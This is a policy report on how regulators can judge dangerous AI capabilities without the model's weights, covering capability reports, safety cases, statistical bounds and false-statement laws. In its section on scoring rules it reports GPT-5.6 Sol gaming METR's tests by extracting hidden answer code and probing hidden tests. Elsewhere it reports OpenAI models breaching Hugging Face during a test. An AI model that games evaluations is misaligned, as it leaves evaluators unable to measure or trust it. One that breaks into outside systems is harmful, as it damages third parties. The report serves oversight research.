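# How regulators can judge dangerous AI capabilities without holding the model's weights

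## Why a regulator may have to judge a model without its weights

Governments have begun to decide which AI models companies may release, to whom, and with what safeguards. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission power to evaluate general-purpose models. In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to voluntarily submit advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. These decisions depend on what someone who wanted to cause harm could do with a model, and the developer usually knows far more about that than officials do. The most direct way for officials to find out would be to test a complete copy of the model themselves, but developers are reluctant to provide one and many governments are reluctant to insist. Officials then have to work from reports, sworn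 statements, outside tests, inspections and technical proofs.

### Weights, evaluations and thresholds

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by putting its input through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers in that calculation that hold what the model has learned. Training sets them by starting from random values and adjusting them a little at a time to improve the outputs. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and software to run it can use, alter and copy the model without the developer's involvement.

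Many leading developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access, so customers send inputs and see only outputs. Others publish the weights for anyone to download. A regulator can download a copy too, but by then nobody can undo the release.

Officials need tests because neither they nor the developer can tell from a model's design what it can do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early and detailed case for government oversight of the most advanced models, partly on the grounds that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected. Its other two reasons were that misuse is hard to prevent once a model is in wide use and that models can spread quickly. Its examples of dangerous capabilities include enabling a non-expert to design and make a biological or chemical weapon, offensive cyber abilities that could cause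 catastrophic harm, and evading human control through deception.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests for one of these abilities. To measure cyber capability, for instance, testers might build a simulated company network with flaws in it, give the model a command line and a goal, and count how often it breaks in. They then compare the result with a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which extra safeguards are required or permission is refused. Where to put the threshold is partly a matter of policy, because evaluation alone cannot settle how much risk a society should accept. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that it was not clear where the line for "sufficiently dangerous" should fall.

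An approval decision is any official decision to permit, restrict or clear a model. Anderljung and colleagues describe a range of options, from unrestricted deployment, through deployment with safeguards, to no deployment. To choose among them, a regulator needs to know what the underlying model can do and how well the safeguards around it hold. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out, and that ability matters more than the safeguards if attackers can get past the refusals or steal the weights.

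### What a regulator could do with a copy

A regulator that had the weights on its own machines, and enough hardware and skill to use them, could do four things that would otherwise require the developer's help or permission.

- It could run as many tests as it liked, in private. The developer would not see the questions, so it could not train a later model to do well on them, and the regulator could include classified material that it would never send to a company's servers.
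- It could train the model further. A short round of extra training can weaken a model's refusals or sharpen its skill in one field, and an official who wants to know what a thief or a determined customer could make of the model has to try something of the kind. Anderljung and colleagues count a model as a frontier model if someone could adapt it to pose a severe risk, even in one narrow domain.
- It could inspect the internals, by recording the calculations that take place while the model answers and altering some of them to see how the answer changes. This may help to show whether a poor result reflects a missing ability or one that the model is not displaying.
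- It could compare its copy with the released model. If the developer publishes the weights, the comparison is simple, because two identical files have the same digital fingerprint. If the developer keeps the released model on its own servers, the regulator can compare only outputs, which is weaker evidence.

The weights are also of little use alone. A regulator needs the right software to run the model properly, and may need the tools and instructions the developer adds to reproduce what customers would get. A regulator with only the weights could easily test something less capable than the product.

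### Why developers and governments resist a transfer

The most serious objection to giving a regulator the weights is the risk of theft. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the loss may go unnoticed, and no one can revoke the copy. Safeguards that depend on the developer's servers, such as filters and account bans, do not apply to the copy. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill on advanced AI, puts unauthorised access to a model's weights first in its list of "critical safety incidents", which also includes loss of control of the model. Each additional place that holds a copy gives thieves another target, and a regulator with copies from several developers would be a particularly attractive one.

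The regulator would therefore need security at least as good as the developer's. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examined seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It concluded that only government-enforced standards, the strictest of the four approaches it compared, offered a high level of security, including defences against other states. The study was about AI companies, but an agency that stored the same weights would face the same attackers. A government would also find it awkward to demand protections from industry that its own laboratory lacked.

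A regulator may also lack the computing capacity to test a model itself. It would need about fifteen specialised chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each just to load the two-terabyte model described above. A serious cyber evaluation may involve hundreds of long attempts, many in parallel, and training the model further would take even more hardware. The regulator would also need engineers who can operate a model they did not build. Mitch and colleagues list authority, resources and expertise among the foundations of a working compliance regime, and found that security gaps were more frequent in regimes whose foundations were weak.

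Developers also have a commercial objection. The weights are very expensive to train, and a competitor who obtained them would have the model without paying to train it. The file can also reveal details of the model's architecture. The objection is not decisive, because governments routinely hold trade secrets under a duty of confidence, but most trade secrets are not a complete working copy of the company's main product.

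A regulator in one country may have to judge a model built by a company in another, whose government may not want the weights to leave. In 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as MeriTalk reported. A government willing to stop foreigners from using a model seems unlikely to let a foreign agency hold the model's weights. If one regulator can demand a copy, others can too, and ten countries with the same rule would mean ten more copies to guard.

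### The case that a dependent regulator is not independent

Leaving the developer in control of access, however, gives it power over the testing. It decides which version the testers see, for how many days, with which tools and at what speed. It may be able to watch their questions arrive, and under a voluntary scheme it can refuse access altogether.

In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and that audits must be mandatory and independent. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026). Ten House members from both parties wrote a letter about an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Their letter said that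 OpenAI was unaware of the breach for roughly a week, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. They concluded that Congress could not rely on the companies' testing protocols or let the companies choose which incidents to report. Federal agencies also depend on the companies for information. After the breach, Senator Chris Van Hollen had to call on OpenAI's chief executive to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

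The worry is well founded, but it supports compulsory powers more directly than a transfer of weights. In its letter, the coalition asks for binding standards and mandatory audits, not for weights. Regulators in other fields also commonly rely on evidence from the companies they regulate. Drug regulators decide largely on trials that manufacturers run and pay for, which is tolerable because the regulators have the legal power to demand the records, inspect the sites and punish falsification. With comparable powers over an AI developer, a regulator could be fairly independent without holding the weights. If it had no engineers, it would still need the developer's help even with a copy. The strength of the independence argument therefore depends on whether a government can compel access and check what it receives.

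### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

A bill in the U.S. Senate would let the Department of Energy ask for the weights. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025. It would give the department 90 days from enactment to set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI systems, and would require their developers to take part.

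The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second without pause, would need almost four months to do that much work. Training computation is an imperfect guide to danger, since better data or methods can produce a more capable model with less computation. The bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition, which would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

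Developers would have to provide the materials necessary for the programme on request. These "may include" the model's weights, code, training data and details of its architecture. The Secretary could therefore ask for the weights, but developers would not have to deposit them automatically. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and the fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

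The testing would be demanding, with classified evaluations, expert teams attacking the model's safeguards, and independent assessments where feasible. But a developer that took part and supplied the materials could release a model that had performed alarmingly, because the bill sets no result that a model must achieve. The findings would go into a report to the developer and into recommendations to Congress, due within 360 days, which could include a licensing system. The bill also appropriates no money for the programme and has no rules on how the department should protect weights in its possession, so it leaves two of the main objections to a transfer unanswered.

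The FRONTIER Act, the House bill mentioned above, would leave much of the work of examining models to outside verifiers. According to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the largest developers would have to retain a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months and refer to the Secretary of Commerce any model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. The Senate bill would let officials examine a model themselves but give them no power to stop it because of what they found.

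S. 2938 has not become law. The *S. 2938* page on LegisLetter, a bill-tracking service, shows no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a member of that committee, joined as a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) said her support might help the bill get a hearing, but expected industry opposition. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that in mid-September the two sponsors were pressing congressional leaders for a vote and arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". The Speaker of the House had signalled that his chamber would not act on AI before the November elections, and President Trump had called fears about AI a hoax.

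The elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a rewritten FRONTIER Act that its Democratic author may pursue without her Republican partner. S. 2938 will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

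### Four questions and an invented case

Suppose a developer called Tarn wants to release a model, Tarn-2. The rules require extra safeguards for any model that can break into at least 20% of a set of realistic company networks without human help. Tarn reports that Tarn-2 broke into three of 50 simulated networks, or 6%, and concludes that the model is below the threshold. The regulator does not have the weights and must decide whether to believe this.

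The question of identity is whether the tested model is the one that Tarn will release. Tarn may have tested the model in March and kept training it until May. Both versions would have the same name, but the later one might be much better at breaking into networks.

The regulator also has to judge relevance, meaning whether Tarn tested the right thing. Suppose 40 of the 50 networks ran old industrial software that an ordinary company would never use, and all three break-ins happened on the other ten. The model then succeeded on 30% of the networks that resemble the ones in the rule. Ten networks are too few for a firm conclusion, but these results don't support the claim that the model's success rate is below 20%.

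A test score also depends on elicitation, the work of getting the best performance a model can give, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts and further training. Suppose Tarn allowed one attempt per network, whereas a real attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent 6% chance of success, ten attempts would break into a given network with probability 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. Real networks differ in difficulty, so the true figure would probably be lower, but it could still be well above the threshold. Tarn may also have counted the model's refusals as failures, in which case the score partly measures how often the model refuses rather than what it can do.

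The last question is whether Tarn's report gives a true account of its testing. Tarn may have run the whole test twice and left out the first run, in which the model broke into 14 networks. Or an engineer may have copied the wrong figure into a table by mistake. The regulator sees a reported figure of 6% in either case.

The regulator needs satisfactory answers to all four questions. An honest report of a thorough test is no basis for a decision if the test was run on the wrong version of the model. With a copy of the weights, the regulator could run the test itself instead of taking Tarn's word for the score. But it would still need to confirm that customers were getting the same model, and it could choose the wrong networks or give up after one attempt just as easily as Tarn did.

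## Capability reports written by the developer

A company that releases a powerful model often publishes a long document, called something like a "system card" or "model card", that describes what the model can do and how the company tested it. A capability report is any written account of this kind, whether the developer publishes it or sends it only to officials. In the invented case of Tarn, the regulator would learn of the 6% break-in rate from a capability report and would have to work out how much of the report to believe.

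### From a threat to a conclusion

A report usually starts by describing who might misuse the model and what they would need from it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for these reports and gives example answers for biological weapons. One example considers a small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make one of the agents that the US government controls most strictly. Laboratory technique is a major obstacle for many such groups, so a developer worried about them would test whether the model can give expert help with laboratory work, rather than test its broader knowledge of biology.

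The developer also needs a threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra defines "Critical" cyber capability as the ability, given suitable tools, to find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and develop new attacks that use them, without human direction at each stage. A single test can't establish this, so the developer has to decide which scores would count as evidence. In another example from McCaslin and colleagues, the threshold is 60% on a multiple-choice laboratory test, the level that science undergraduates reach. A score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill, because the test is probably much easier than the real work, but a score above 60% is only weak evidence that the model has the skill. The developer should set these thresholds before it sees any results, so that it can't choose them to suit the results.

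A report should also describe the test itself, including the number of questions, the answer format and the grading. The format can change the finding. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology troubleshooting test on which OpenAI's o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1, when OpenAI asked the models to choose one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires them to pick out every correct answer. o3 then scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format may have hidden a real improvement.

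A reader also needs to know how hard the developer tried to draw out the model's capabilities, including whether the model's refusals and filters were active. The token limit matters too, because more tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) can give a model more room to plan and to recover from mistakes. Six days after the date on its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in one passage, so readers of the first version had the wrong idea of the conditions.

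The results should come with the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and, where possible, a comparison with people. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model's scores on chemical and biological tests only with those of other Gemini models. That showed progress, but gave little idea of whether the scores were worrying. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (On the virology test the comparison favoured the model, because the experts had faced the harder format.)

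Finally, the developer draws a conclusion, which may rest on a comparison with an earlier model. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier of capability beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly argues that the new model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk (risk from a model that acts against its developer's intentions). Such comparisons save a lot of work, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the new one, and a model that is no more capable overall may still be better at one dangerous task.

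OpenAI reached the opposite kind of conclusion about Astra, which it described as its first model at the Critical cyber level. It had already said that it would initially limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers. A regulator can accept a finding of danger more readily than a reassuring one, because a few well-documented successes are enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, whereas showing that it can't depends on every step described above. The developer also has less reason to invent a finding that restricts its own product, although a reputation for power may have some marketing value.

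### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice, sets out one way to meet them. Developers can also show compliance by other means, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, with the Commission's enforcement due to begin on 2 August 2026. Those that sign the chapter agree to write a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. Among other things, it has to contain:

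- a detailed justification for why the model's risks are acceptable, with safety margins, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold;
- all evaluation results relevant to those risks, with an account of the tasks, scoring, elicitation and any comparison with humans;
- a comparison between the risks with safeguards in place and the risks when testers have drawn out the model's full ability;
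- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and many more if the AI Office asks for them;
- a description of the access and resources that internal and external testers had.

The chapter also requires elicitation to at least match what the relevant misusers could manage. Testers should have enough time and suitable access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter describes at least 20 business days as appropriate in most cases.

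This is much more than a developer has to put in a voluntary system card, and the AI Office receives it without redactions, except any that national security law requires. However, the report isn't due until the model goes on the market, and it can arrive up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim version. The interim version must include the justification but not necessarily the test results, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before officials see the test results behind the decision to release it. The Model Report helps the AI Office check that decision only after the company has made it.

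### Safety cases and declared assumptions

The justification in a Model Report resembles what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument that a risk is acceptable in a particular setting. Engineers start with an overall claim, break it into smaller claims that together would make it true, and attach evidence to each. Tarn's overall claim might be that Tarn-2 would not seriously help anyone break into company networks. To support it, Tarn would need to show that its 50 test networks were no harder to break into than real ones, that it had drawn out the model's full ability, and that the model on sale would be no more capable than the one it tested.

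This format makes gaps easier to see than a list of scores does. Tarn would have to defend its choice of networks explicitly, and 40 networks running old industrial software would be hard to defend. But the developer writes the argument to reach a particular conclusion, and may leave out problems it hasn't noticed or would prefer not to raise.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to make developers list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, with outside experts to review the answers. They identify three for an existing model:

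- The developer has considered all the relevant ways in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous task they stand in for.
- The testers have drawn out the model's abilities adequately.

The second assumption, that a model can succeed at the real task only if it can pass the test, is more demanding than it may look. If the model could reach the same end by a route the test doesn't cover, its failure is weak evidence of safety. Forecasts about future models need further assumptions, for instance that warning signs will appear early enough for testers to catch them before the dangerous ability emerges.

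Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the threat is human misuse. Testers can have an advantage over misusers because they can work with versions that lack safety training and can train them further, while the public gets only monitored access. For a model that might cause harm on its own, testers would need to find something close to the true limit of its abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone could currently show that testers had found it.

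They would halt development when a developer's justifications are inadequate. They also say that many of the assumptions cannot be well justified at present, so applying the rule strictly could stop a large part of frontier development. A regulator could instead require the list of assumptions and decide case by case how to respond to those that are poorly justified. The three assumptions for existing models cover only two of the four questions, relevance and elicitation. A developer could justify all three and still test the wrong version of the model or misreport the results.

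### How complete published reports are

STREAM, the standard from McCaslin and colleagues, is a checklist of 28 criteria for reports on tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The criteria cover the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, performance, comparison with a baseline, and interpretation. A scorer gives each criterion one point, half a point or nothing. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can share it with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. The standard measures only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for clearly reporting a bad test.

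Reed and colleagues, all of whom had worked on STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two analysts scored the report separately, then all three authors settled any disagreements. The companies had a chance to object. Between them, the companies met 16 of the 23 criteria in the summary at least partly, and eight of those fully, but no single account of a test came close to that combined total. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and eight of 22 for another. Anthropic's highest count was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was five of 19.

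None of the companies met the remaining seven criteria. The reports contained no example questions, no full description of elicitation, and no concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned the conclusions. These gaps are serious because a regulator needs example questions to judge whether a test is relevant and a description of the methods to judge the elicitation.

The three scored reports were chosen from companies whose reports were already unusually detailed, and some other companies had published no report on their flagship models. The typical report at the time was therefore probably worse. But all three reports came out before STREAM, and the scores don't show whether reports in 2026 have the same gaps.

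### How much a reported rate supports

Suppose a complete and honest report contains the statement that a model failed all 30 attempts at a dangerous task. The measured success rate is zero, but a model that sometimes succeeds could also fail 30 times in a row. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

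*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

If a model fails all 30 attempts at a task, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true success rate is about 9.5%. If the true rate were higher than that, 30 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts on average would still fail all 30 about 21% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out such a model. To bring the bound below 1%, the developer would need 299 attempts without a success.

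The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Thirty attempts often means something like ten tries at each of three tasks. If the model either always fails or always succeeds at a given task, the repeats add no information, and the developer has only three observations. The upper bound on the success rate after three failures out of three is 63%.

The calculation also assumes that the developer reports every run. Suppose the true success rate is 9.5% and a developer runs the 30-attempt test five times, perhaps with slightly different prompts. There is about a 23% chance that at least one of the five tests produces no successes. If the developer reports only that test, the reader will apply a 5% error rate to a result that had a 23% chance of occurring.

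Even when these assumptions hold, the bound applies only to tasks like those in the test, under the same conditions. Tarn's three successes in 50 give an upper bound of about 15%, below the 20% threshold, but the model's three successes in ten on the realistic networks give an upper bound of about 61%. More tests on old industrial software would have made the 15% figure more precise but no more relevant. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, recommends that evaluators explain what a higher score is supposed to mean and whether the tasks test different sets of skills, because a single average can hide differences between them.

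### When the scoring rule decides the result

A success rate is only meaningful if there is a sensible rule for what counts as a success. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, faced this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task would take a human, not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

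METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, its submissions included code designed to reveal information about the hidden tests. The estimate depended on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
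|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

After discarding the attempts, METR had no data on several of the informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval in the middle row. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

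There is a reasonable case for each rule. If the question is whether the model can do long software tasks as instructed, a cheating attempt is a failure. But the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability, which is a reason to discard the attempt. If the regulator is worried about hacking, finding and exploiting a flaw in the test environment is evidence of a relevant skill, though it does not show that the model could have done the original task.

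A summary that gave only one of these figures could badly mislead a regulator. GPT-5.6 Sol looks roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 at 11.3 hours, as Transformer noted, but far ahead of it at 270 hours. METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

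### What a regulator can check on paper

A report can name the version that the developer tested, but it can't prove that customers will get the same one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model offered with two levels of safeguards, so readers need to know which level each result refers to. Products also change after release. On 29 September, almost four weeks after the launch, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to its Astra system card about always-on agents that run on the model. Tests of the original product may reveal little about an agent that works continuously. The EU chapter addresses part of this problem. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its original justification, it must finish an updated report before the change goes on the market. The AI Office still depends on the company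 to recognise and declare the change.

Relevance is easier to judge from a document. A specialist with a description of the threat, some example tasks and the scoring rules can often tell whether the test was suitable without using the model. From a list of Tarn's 50 networks, the specialist could see the problem with 40 of them. On elicitation, the specialist could see that Tarn allowed only one attempt per network, but could not tell from the report how much better the model would have done with more effort, and Tarn might not know either.

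Truthful reporting is the hardest of the four to check. A developer can mislead without writing anything false, for instance by reporting only tests run with safeguards active, which would make the model look less dangerous than it would be once someone bypassed them. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. In AI, they cite companies that tested several variants of a model to do well on general benchmarks, or compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. They say similar practices could arise in safety testing in the future.

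There is some evidence that detailed disclosure lets outsiders find errors. SecureBio's results showed that the o3 report had probably missed an improvement. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared Anthropic's system card with the company's safety policy. He found that the card described a change to the biological and chemical threshold as a "clarification", while the policy called it a revision. In his view the new threshold was strictly harder for a model to reach, because it required the model to substitute for scarce, world-leading expertise rather than just give significant help. A regulator who had read only the card could easily have missed the change. Developers also correct themselves in public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a changelog that records a corrected benchmark score and a passage reworded to match a commitment the company had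 made in an earlier card.

Outsiders made these discoveries by comparing published documents or by running models they had access to. They can't repeat a test that relied on a private version of the model or on secret questions, and McCaslin and colleagues accept that even a very detailed report may not make this possible. Outsiders also can't find a test that the developer never mentioned. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a system that brings together evaluation results, has the same limitation because it can only include results that someone has made public.

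The five random samples in the EU's Model Report would help the AI Office spot bad grading, although the company draws the samples. A record made in advance would do more to prevent selective reporting. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that companies state before training which teams will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks, so that others can later check whether they did so. A regulator could also require Tarn to register each test before running it. The suppressed first run, in which Tarn-2 broke into 14 networks, would then appear in the register as a test without a result.

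Tarn could still run a test without registering it. The regulator would need access to the company's computer records or an employee willing to talk to discover this. It could also try to deter Tarn with penalties for false reports, which work best when a named person is accountable for a report's contents.

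## Sworn statements and auditors' opinions

A regulator that can't check every claim in a capability report can ask someone to take legal responsibility for it. In a sworn statement, a named person signs an account of the facts and faces penalties if they know it is false. For an auditor's opinion, an independent auditor examines the developer's claims and signs a conclusion on whether the evidence supports them. Both can give the regulator more reason to believe the measurements it already has, though a sworn statement adds no new measurements of the model and an auditor may add only a few.

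### Claims that someone could prove false

Suppose Tarn's chief executive signs a statement that Tarn-2 is safe to release. "Safe" has no agreed meaning, and she may sincerely believe the statement. To punish her for lying, a prosecutor would have to show that the model was unsafe in some definite sense and that she knew it. Even if criminals later used Tarn-2 to attack hospitals, she could say that she had made an honest judgement.

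Now suppose that she signs this instead:

> Between 3 and 21 March, Tarn ran the tests listed in Annex A on the model file whose digital fingerprint appears in Annex B. Annex C gives the result of every run, including runs that staff stopped early and runs they later excluded.

This statement is false if Tarn left out the first run, in which the model broke into 14 networks. Computer logs could prove that the run took place, and an email to the chief executive could prove that she knew about it.

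The second statement claims much less than the first but is more useful to a regulator. It covers truthful reporting and identifies the version Tarn tested. To fully cover whether the tested model is the one released, Tarn would also have to promise to release the same file and report any later change. The statement doesn't show that the 50 networks were suitable or that one attempt per network was enough.

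The chief executive probably didn't run the tests herself, so her signature is only as reliable as what her staff told her. A regulator could ask for a second signature from the head of the testing team, who would know about an abandoned run. It could also ask the chief executive to describe what she did to check the report before signing.

### What "knowingly false" means in US law

The United States has a general law against lying to the federal government. Under *18 U.S. Code § 1001*, anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement in a matter within the government's jurisdiction can go to prison for up to five years, or eight in terrorism cases. The same penalties apply to knowingly using a false document or concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". The person doesn't have to be under oath. A false capability report could therefore be a crime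 if Tarn sent it to a federal agency, perhaps even under a voluntary testing scheme, but a false system card that Tarn only posted on its website might not be.

A statement is material if it could influence the agency's decision. Reporting a break-in rate of 6% when the true rate is 28% would clearly qualify if the threshold is 20%. The person's knowledge is harder to prove. Prosecutors must show that the person knew the statement was false, and since 2014 the Justice Department has accepted that "willfully" also requires knowing that making the statement was unlawful. An engineer who accidentally copies the wrong figure into a table commits no crime, and neither does an executive who believes a mistaken report. But courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it.

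Federal agents investigate these cases and federal prosecutors bring them, usually after something makes them suspicious. TRAC, a research group that tracks federal prosecutions, counted 190 convictions under the section in fiscal year 2026 through March. The count shows that prosecutors use the law, but not whether they could win a case that depended on how a company had tested an AI model.

### Certificates that company officers sign

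Section 1001 punishes false statements but doesn't require anyone to make a statement. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires statements about company accounts. Under one of its two certification rules, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Corporate responsibility for financial reports*, the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report and that, "based on the officer's knowledge", it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission. They must also certify that they have set up internal controls and recently evaluated them. An officer who has made no effort to learn what is happening in the company can't honestly sign that part.

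The other rule, in Justia's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021), requires the same two officers to attach a written statement to each periodic report that contains financial statements. An officer who certifies a report knowing it doesn't meet the law's requirements faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the officer does so willfully.

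This is a reasonable model for AI, but accountants have detailed rules, settled over decades, about what counts as revenue or debt. No comparable rules exist for deciding whether a developer has drawn out a model's full ability. An AI certificate would work best for the parts of a report that resemble bookkeeping, such as the list of runs, the model version and the safeguards that were active.

California came close to requiring such certificates. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* describes the version of Senate Bill 1047 that the state senate passed in 2024. A developer could have certified that it had reasonably excluded the possibility that its model had extremely hazardous capabilities, such as enabling the creation of biological weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Otherwise, it would have had to take precautions against dangerous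 use. Certifying this would have been closer to declaring the model safe than to declaring that all results had been disclosed, because the developer would have had to reach a conclusion about everything the model might do.

Early drafts also made it perjury to submit a false certificate. In August 2024 the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replaced the criminal penalties with civil ones. The final text required an annual statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, with a description of how that officer had verified it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

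### State laws on false statements

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Under the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models or about how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their published safety framework. No named officer has to sign anything, so only the company is responsible for its statements.

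Unlike section 1001, the law doesn't require the state to prove that the company knew a statement was false. It exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so a company that sincerely believed its own report but had no reasonable basis for it would not qualify. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, legislators added the exemption late in the process and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The maximum is now $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to the larger developers, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

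In the online discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a commenter objected that this kind of rule would lead companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, because any statement might later count as misleading. This may well happen in interviews and blog posts. It is less of a problem for formal reports, because the law requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. But these are only summaries, so a cautious lawyer could still leave out a good deal.

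New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar prohibition. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from *knowingly* making false or materially misleading statements in or about their safety documents. The state then amended the Act, and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the amended version as sharing a regulatory template with California's and Illinois's laws. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

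All these laws depend on someone discovering the falsehood. California's law creates no inspection body that could re-run a developer's tests, so employees are especially important. The law protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation or a specific and substantial danger, and may not use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

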